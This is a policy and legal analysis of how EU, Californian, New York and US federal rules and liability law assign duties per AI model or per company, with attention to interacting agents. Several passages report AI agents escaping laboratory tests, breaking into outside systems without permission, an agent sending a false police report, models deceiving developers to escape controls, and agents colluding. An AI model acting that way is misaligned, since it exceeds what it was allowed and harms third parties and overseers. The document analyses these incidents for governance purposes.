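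Counting each model separately makes more sense if dangerous abilities come from large training runs. A hundred models that each know too little to help design a virus may still know too little between them. The EU's rules follow this reasoning closely. The Commission won't exempt a model just because its developer has added good safeguards, since in its view the model still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. Biden's order likewise covered models whose makers had tried to block dangerous uses. This approach is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the hundred models might do when they work together.

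California's legislature also considered the cost to companies, and for now it chose to spare smaller companies and those behind the frontier. It wrote in SB 53's findings that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new laws may then be necessary.

The revenue test does not depend on what a model can do. If two companies each trained an identical model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one had revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million, only the first would have the fuller duties. A well-funded start-up with no customers yet could train a model using ten times the threshold amount of compute and still avoid those duties.

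## Duties that governments attach to each model

A compute threshold determines only whether a law applies to a given model or developer. The law's duties may concern the model, such as a risk assessment before launch, or the company, such as a plan for handling accidents. The EU and California impose both kinds of duty.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives that detail in a 40-page chapter on safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Signing isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

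### The Code of Practice, step by step

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It starts by identifying the systemic risks "stemming from the model". Every signatory must consider four: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as risks to economic security or public mental health, and write scenarios for how each risk might cause harm.

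Next, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then works out how harm could happen and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Under the Code, evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days. The Financial Times reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

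The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For the four compulsory risks, it must define risk levels based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case testers missed an ability or a safeguard fails. If the risks are too high, the developer must add protections or restrict the model and then repeat the assessment.

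The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to justify the decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can allow 15 more business days if the developer sends a shorter interim report. The Code does not require developers to wait for the Office's approval before launch.

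The Code also imposes duties before and after launch. During development, signatories must run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing used or the number of people with access. After launch, they must update the Model Report if they have good reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or more running time, or because someone has invented a better test. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

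A developer that learned of a new technique for making its year-old model better at hacking would therefore probably have to reassess the model, even if it had no launch planned. The risk explanation predicts this. The public might never hear about the reassessment, because updates go to the AI Office and developers have to publish summaries only where doing so helps manage the risk. So the lack of retests on OpenAI's public safety page doesn't prove that OpenAI hasn't done any.

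The Code requires less for a model that stays inside the company. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to develop or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code firmly requires the full assessment and the Model Report only before the model reaches the market. OpenAI might never have owed the Office a Model Report on the research model behind most of the July break-in if it had never planned to sell that model.

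### What counts as one model

The safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but it defines "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools and safeguards. When developers assess risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

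Under this definition, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would be versions of one model, since they share their weights. Anthropic could not assess only the version with the stricter filters. The definition also covers part of what this reference calls a system, because giving a model a web browser can create a new version of it. Samwald and colleagues go further in the chapter's introductory principles, where they ask developers to consider what other software they can reasonably foresee people connecting to the model.

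A developer may write a single Model Report for several models, but only if nobody could understand the assessment or safeguards for one without the others. Fable might qualify, because its safeguards rely partly on passing questions to an Opus model. Under this rule, the developer may describe two models together but doesn't have to test them together. It can't combine models in a Model Report simply because it prefers to, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

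### Relief for similar models

The Code lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model for a particular risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no other difference likely to make the new model more dangerous.

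If the model passes, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. A model that passes for every risk also doesn't need the six-monthly updates. This saves work on small upgrades, but risk could build up slowly if each model became the reference for the next. A model that was already on sale when the Code appeared can be a reference without going through the Code's full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

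The developer also needs to know enough about the reference model, including its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same about someone else's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Suppose a start-up trains a model weaker than Fable on every test. Anthropic could use Fable as a reference for an equally weak model of its own, but the start-up almost certainly couldn't, because it has no access to Fable's weights.

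The two weaker models might be equally dangerous, so this difference comes more from what each company can see than from the risk. The difference is still reasonable, because benchmark scores alone don't show why the reference model is safe.

Elsewhere, the Code does allow comparisons with other companies' models. A developer doesn't have to follow the rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The developer doesn't need inside knowledge of the downloadable model to use this exemption.

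### Collusion and other interactions

Samwald and colleagues include interaction failures in their list of possible sources of risk, such as a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI systems and towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. They separately list interactions with other AI models and systems, and the number of businesses that use the model.

If developer A has signed the Code and its model counts as having systemic risk, it has to take relevant sources like these into account when it identifies risks, so it should at least notice the loop between purchasing and pricing agents. It then has to decide whether the loop is a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market.

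One chain's $1 million bill is far too small. A loop involving 20,000 shops might be large enough, but developer A could argue that it isn't specific to advanced models, since a much weaker model could also follow an instruction to order early when prices rise. If developer A is right, the Code doesn't require it to analyse the loop further.

If developer A treats the loop as systemic, it must analyse the loop and test the model. Its tests must match the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools they give it. The Code suggests simulations as one method, so developer A could put fifty purchasing agents into a simulated market. But it could also test a single agent and cover the others in a written scenario, because the Code never specifically requires a group test. It would be harder to argue that developer A must include the wholesaler's agent in a simulation, since it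 has to consider particular connections to other software only if it knows about them.

Similarly, after launch, developer A must monitor its model in the systems it provides or operates itself. For systems that other companies run, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and incident reports. It also mentions ways for agents to identify themselves and communicate safely, but only as examples of possible safeguards.

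A developer therefore has to consider interaction failures but doesn't necessarily have to test for them. This could change without a new law, because the Code requires testing methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". There were few good ways of testing teams of agents when the Code was written. Experiments like those of Srinivasan and Paliskara now give the AI Office some basis for asking why a developer that sells such teams hasn't tested them, if the risk is large enough to count as systemic.

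### Who answers for a modified model

Customers who train a model further rarely take on a provider's duties, because those duties apply only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission says it set this threshold high to support innovation. Even a customer that exceeds it has duties only for its own modification.

The test doesn't apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), when that developer later changes its model, the result is "never a new model", whether the change comes before or after the model goes on the market.

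The earlier model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, the result is still the same model, but a customer who does exactly the same training becomes the provider of a new one. The weights could be identical in both cases, so the difference depends on who made the change, not on how dangerous the weights are. The original developer already has duties, and this rule gives the customer duties that would otherwise fall to nobody.

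If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the Model Report's justification, it must redo the relevant parts of the full assessment before releasing the change, even if the changed version counts as the same model. Counting versions as the same model mainly saves the developer from starting a new file for each one.

The test works less well for small changes that have large effects. Suppose a customer fine-tunes the same model on 100 million tokens of text to remove its refusals. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the amount that would make the customer a provider. The customer could therefore make the model considerably easier to misuse without taking on any of a provider's duties. The Code addresses this by requiring the original developer to build safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them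 by fine-tuning. This puts the duty on the company best able to protect the weights, although that company won't know what each customer has done to them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for a year. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

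The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

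By then the Commission had a harder problem than missing paperwork. Models had entered other organisations' systems during testing, rather than through products sold to customers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

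The Commission says the law covers such cases. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Others doubt this. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear which rule applies when an agent escapes from a laboratory test into another company's network. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

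The duty to report serious incidents is also unclear. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but it filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

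In October the dispute became a formal inquiry. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

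Some of these questions are about how a company runs its laboratories, and the answers may be the same for every model it trains. The strongest sanctions still apply to individual models. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall is little use against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is now using a different one. He suggested that regulators could restrict internet access until a company solves its safety problems. Such an order would apply to what the company does, whichever model it is using.

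The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission hasn't yet shown how much its powers let it do inside an AI lab.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 separates duties for models from duties for companies more clearly than the EU's Code does. The main duty for each model is to publish a transparency report, which a frontier developer must do before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Smaller developers only need to report basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

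A developer can use a system card as the transparency report if it contains this information, so the law makes existing practice compulsory with few changes. Developers also decide what counts as a substantial modification, although large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. OpenAI, for example, would use its own criteria to determine whether GPT-6.1 Terra needed a new report.

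Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A model used only by the developer's own staff doesn't need a transparency report. The law instead covers such models through duties on the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, and one summary can cover several models.

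A large developer must also publish one safety framework for all its frontier models, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company will manage the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can involve "one or more" of a company's models. The definition covers only deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it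 does not count. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably have to meet the deception criterion to qualify.

Interaction failures mostly fall outside SB 53, even where its duties apply to the whole company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Suppose the ordering loop cost 2,000 chains $1 million each. The $2 billion loss would exceed the damage threshold, but that would not be enough to bring it under the law, because the agents would only have placed orders that their owners had authorised.

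Like California's law, the amended RAISE Act in New York requires a report for each model and a framework for the company. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The original version of the Act would also have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This per-model duty was much stronger than California's because it would have restricted the launch. The legislature removed it when it adopted California's wording. Under either law, a developer can release a model it has assessed as dangerous without breaking the reporting rules, as long as it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly.

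### Federal access and Anthropic's withdrawn models

The US federal government has no comparable statute, but in 2026 it intervened in individual releases more directly than either state. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

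On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, despite the order's wording, the withdrawal and the limits on GPT-5.6's first release amount to licensing in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to treat a voluntary request as compulsory.

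Early access applies to a particular model, because officials can't test next month's release without knowing which model it is. It also ties assessment more closely to launch, since the 30 days are counted back from the release date. The withdrawal, by contrast, affected Anthropic's models when they were already available. It showed that a government can act against a model after launch, though this seriously harms the customers who depend on it.

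It is unclear whether officials test only the model or also the products and groups of agents that people build with it. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not give details of its testing framework. A team with 30 days and access to one developer's model could run many copies of it together. To test how different developers' models interact, the team would need access from several developers, and the government is one of the few bodies that could ask for this.

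### Which duties need a single model

A duty must attach to a single model if carrying it out requires first specifying which model it applies to. Many of the duties don't meet this test.

| Duty | Where it applies | Does it need a single model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | EU Code | Usually, though one report can cover closely linked models |
| Transparency report | California, New York | Yes |
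| Early access for officials | US federal practice | Yes |
| Withdrawal or recall | EU, US federal practice | Yes |
| Safety framework | EU Code, California, New York | No |
| Incident report | EU Code, California, New York | No, though the EU report must name the model involved |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California | No |
| Executives responsible for risk | EU Code | No |

The duties that have to apply to a specific model mostly concern putting it on the market. Customers, officials and the developer all need to know which product they are discussing, and a regulator has to name a product to remove it from sale. These are good reasons to keep a file on each model, but they don't show that the file should contain only tests of that model on its own.

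Duties on the company are better suited to harms that involve several models. The Code requires signatories to put a senior executive in charge of managing systemic risk, and that executive could order a test of ten models working together. California could ask for the results of such tests in the summaries it already receives every three months. Neither change would need a new unit of regulation, because the company already answers for all ten models. However, the Code and SB 53 don't explicitly require a company to test its models together.

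## Liability: tracing a harm to a product and a defendant

Regulators can ask a company to test its models before anything goes wrong, but lawsuits mostly come after someone has suffered a loss and wants another person or company to pay for it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes liability law as America's "current default governance mechanism" for the development of frontier AI. Claimants have to name a defendant and say what was wrong with its conduct or product, which is much easier when one company's chatbot caused the harm than when two companies' agents caused it together.

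### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims rely on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this lack of care caused them damage. Much depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm.

A product liability claimant must show that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, and that the defendant made or sold the product. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, many courts expect the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm.

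Under either kind of law, only a person or a company can be liable for damages, not a model. The defective product may be a whole app, and a court can find the app defective without deciding whether the model inside it was safe.

Liability still gives a developer a good reason to keep a safety file on each model. If someone sues over a chatbot's advice, the court will want to know which version gave the advice, how the developer tested it, and what the developer told customers about its dangers. A developer with a thorough system card can argue that it took reasonable care. Most lawsuits are about one product, so a company preparing for them will tend to document each product separately.

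### Chatbots as products

In the best-known American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. The company argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims.

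In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let those claims go ahead. She ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims were about defects in it rather than "ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia could therefore argue that the designers had made the characters seem too much like real people, but she might not have been able to sue over a character's opinion.

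The judge also allowed Garcia to sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model and helped build it into the app, and that the model's humanlike manner had made the app defective. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But at this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true. The parties settled before the court could decide whether the app was defective, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

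In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. They are suing over defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition (MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*). According to Mondaq, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. Families' cases against OpenAI were still in progress in San Francisco when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026.

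By February 2026 a California court had coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The claimants say the company rushed ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing. The two sides disagree about what the product is. The Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, which gives the claimants' side, traces the cases to a single model, GPT-4o. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is named after the whole chatbot. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the claimants are right, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o will probably be central evidence.

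Courts have had the same difficulty with social media. The National Law Review contrasts two rulings. A California court dismissed a claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court considered each disputed feature separately. Under the federal court's approach, the product can be a single feature, which is much smaller than a model or an app.

Eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

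### Who pays for the hardware chain's loss

In the earlier example, a hardware chain's purchasing agent and a wholesaler's pricing agent responded to each other in ways that increased the chain's orders until it owed roughly $1 million for stock it could not sell. Causation would be the easy part of a lawsuit, because the orders would not have grown without both agents and courts are used to harms with more than one cause.

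The first obstacle is that the chain lost only money; nobody was injured and nothing broke. In most American states, someone who has lost only money because a product worked badly usually can't sue for negligence or product liability and has to rely on a contract instead. The chain's contract with developer A very likely limits what A has to pay, and the chain has no contract with developer B. It could ask the wholesaler to cancel the orders, but it had authorised its agent to buy.

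The chain would also have to identify a defect, even though both agents followed their instructions. It might propose an alternative design in which a person must approve any order above $100,000. That rule would have stopped the sixth order, for about $122,000, and limited the total to about $328,000. But a court could well decide that the chain should have put such a limit in its own instructions.

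Suppose the chain overcomes the first obstacle and proves $1 million in damage. The result then depends on what the court decides about the two products and on how the state divides liability.

| Court's decision | Developer A owes | Developer B owes | The chain's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are jointly and severally liable | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Nothing, if either can pay it all |
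| A is 60% at fault and B 40%, and each owes only its share | $600,000 | $400,000 | Nothing, if both can pay |
| Neither product is defective, and nobody was negligent | Nothing | Nothing | $1 million |

Under joint and several liability, the chain can collect the whole $1 million from either developer, but only once. If A pays it all and the court has split the fault 60/40, A can claim $400,000 from B. The rules differ most when one developer is bankrupt. If B has no money, A bears the missing $400,000 under joint and several liability, but the chain bears it if each developer owes only its share. This is a real risk for claimants, since Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

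The chain's own carelessness could also reduce the award. If the court found the chain half responsible, the chain could recover no more than $500,000 in most states, and nothing in some.

The outcome in the last row of the table is the most likely. Courts normally leave a loss with whoever suffered it unless they find a defect, a careless act or a broken contract. Neither developer would then have to pay, so the lawsuit would give them little reason to start testing for ordering loops.

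### Several contributors and unknown ones

American courts have developed special rules for harms with several possible defendants. One of them, the component rule that Garcia used against Google, applies when one company's part goes into another company's product. The maker of the part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into the product and that integration made the product defective.

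Developer A's model is a component of the purchasing agent. If A only sold access to the model, it is much like a steelmaker whose sound steel went into a customer's badly designed bridge. The chain could sue A more easily if A's engineers had helped write the agent's buying rules. The component rule doesn't help the chain against developer B, because B's model was never part of the purchasing agent. The two agents were separate products that interacted in a market.

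Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye but couldn't prove whose shot it was. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. The rule might help a firm that knows its database was wiped by an agent from one of two careless companies, but doesn't know which company. The hardware chain doesn't need the rule, because it knows which agents were involved and that both contributed.

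Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 California case. Women had become ill because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they couldn't find out which company had made the pills. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company liable in proportion to its sales. A company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million award.

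Dividing liability by market share was reasonable for DES because the companies all used the same formula. But the experiments with agents sharing a computing budget showed that AI models behave differently from one another, so a developer with 30% of the market might be responsible for almost none of the ordering loops or for nearly all of them.

Alternative and market-share liability address cases where a plaintiff can't prove who caused a harm. In the hardware example, the chain can prove who caused the harm, but not that anyone did something wrong or sold a defective product. These doctrines therefore fit interaction failures badly, except where the agents involved are anonymous.

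Anonymous AI agents could become a serious problem on the open internet. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments register autonomous agents and require them to be identifiable. She also wants a register of the most advanced models. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, as employers check that a person may legally work. A register of agents would help claimants find a defendant, but they would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

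### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. An introductory recital adds that developers of AI systems are manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes.

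The hardware chain could not claim under the Directive, which compensates only individuals, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but excludes property used only for work and any data used for work.

Suppose a family has two AI agents at home, from different companies. One controls the heating and switches it off when the house gets close to the limit of its electricity supply. The other charges the car with whatever capacity is spare. On a freezing night the heating goes off, the car charger takes the spare capacity, and the house stays so close to its limit that the heating never comes back on. The pipes burst and cause €30,000 of damage.

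To decide whether either agent was defective, a court would have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products, including connected ones, that people are likely to use with it. This is much closer to a duty to consider interaction failures than anything in the American cases. A company that had tested its heating agent only in a house with no other large appliances would find it hard to argue that a car charger was unforeseeable.

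If both agents were defective, the two companies could be jointly and severally liable, and the family could collect all €30,000 from either. If only the charging agent was defective, its maker would still owe the family the full amount, because its liability isn't reduced when another company's product contributes to the harm. Companies can't limit this liability by contract. If neither agent was defective, the family, like the hardware chain, would get nothing under the Directive.

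The heating company might have built its agent on developer A's model. A would then also be liable if a defect in its model had made the agent defective. A could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the heating company's design or instructions. A's records of how it tested the model would be useful evidence, so the Directive gives component makers another reason to document each model separately.

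The Directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

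The rule on technical cases could matter a great deal for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that developers can't explain in any detail why a generative AI system picks one word over another or occasionally makes a mistake. The National Law Review cites this as a difficulty for claimants who must identify a design flaw.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control. Developers usually keep control over models they host, so good test results from launch day would be only a partial defence. If fear of liability were the main reason for safety testing, we would expect developers to keep retesting these models after launch.

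The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have given the hardware chain more help. It would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left such claims to each country's own law.

### The first lawsuits over agents

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has led to several lawsuits. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

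LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. This law would therefore do little to weaken Developer A's defense in the hardware case, since its best argument is that the purchasing agent followed the chain's instructions.

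California's own suit followed on 16 November (Katz 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing over unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't need to show that any particular model was a defective product.

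Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than damages. It lists incidents such as an OpenAI agent accessing an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

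These claims are still allegations, but they show that a lawsuit over a group of agents doesn't have to focus on one model. If a single company ran all the agents, the claimant can hold it responsible for what they did together, without working out which agent did what. Ball, who opposes most liability for AI developers, wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute a company's liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. It is much harder to sue over agents that belong to different companies and were each doing their job.

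### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Ideally, that person will then take the precaution, and society will spend less on accidents and precautions combined.

For the single hardware chain, the cheapest precaution was probably a spending limit in the agent's instructions. Suppose setting the limit takes an employee an hour and costs $50. Developer A doesn't know how many hammers the chain sells and would have to spend far more to work out the right limit. On Calabresi's argument, the chain should bear its own loss.

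The answer changes if 20,000 shops use agents built on A's model. Setting their limits separately would cost 20,000 × $50 = $1 million, and some shops would forget. If A could give every new purchasing agent a sensible default limit for $200,000, it would be cheaper for A to set the limits, provided they didn't block too many useful orders. If all the agents traded in one marketplace, its operator might be able to prevent the harm for even less by limiting how fast prices can rise.

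Courts can't easily make these calculations, and Ball thinks the American system often puts the cost on the wrong company. Claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest of the three companies for an American claimant to sue, however small its part in the harm.

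Ball also argues that developers usually shouldn't be liable when customers misuse their models, just as a phone company isn't liable for fraud committed by telephone. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen. Since people use intelligence in almost everything they do, Ball finds it hard to say what misuse of a humanlike intelligence its maker could not have foreseen. Ball would let private bodies certify developers and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

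The phone company comparison works better for fraud than for the ordering loop, where nobody misused anything. A developer also usually has more control over an agent's default settings than a phone company has over a conversation. A yearly audit of the whole developer could at least check whether it had tested its agents together, which a lawsuit over one chatbot probably wouldn't do.

### Tests as evidence of knowledge

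Suppose developer A runs fifty purchasing agents in a simulated market and prices spiral upwards in 8 runs out of 100. If A releases the product unchanged and a customer later loses money in the same kind of price spiral, the customer's lawyers can demand the test results and argue that A knew about the danger. If A had never run the test, the lawyers would not have this evidence. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against a test that no law clearly requires.

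Claimants use what companies know against them. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI, partly because of allegations that Google's internal reports had found dangers in an earlier model. California accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous", and LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The four nonprofits quote a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the insurance industry could cover.

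Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about hacking tests, arguing that developers have little reason to look for dangers they can't remove. It is hard to know how often developers skip tests for this reason, because they rarely announce which tests they decided not to run.

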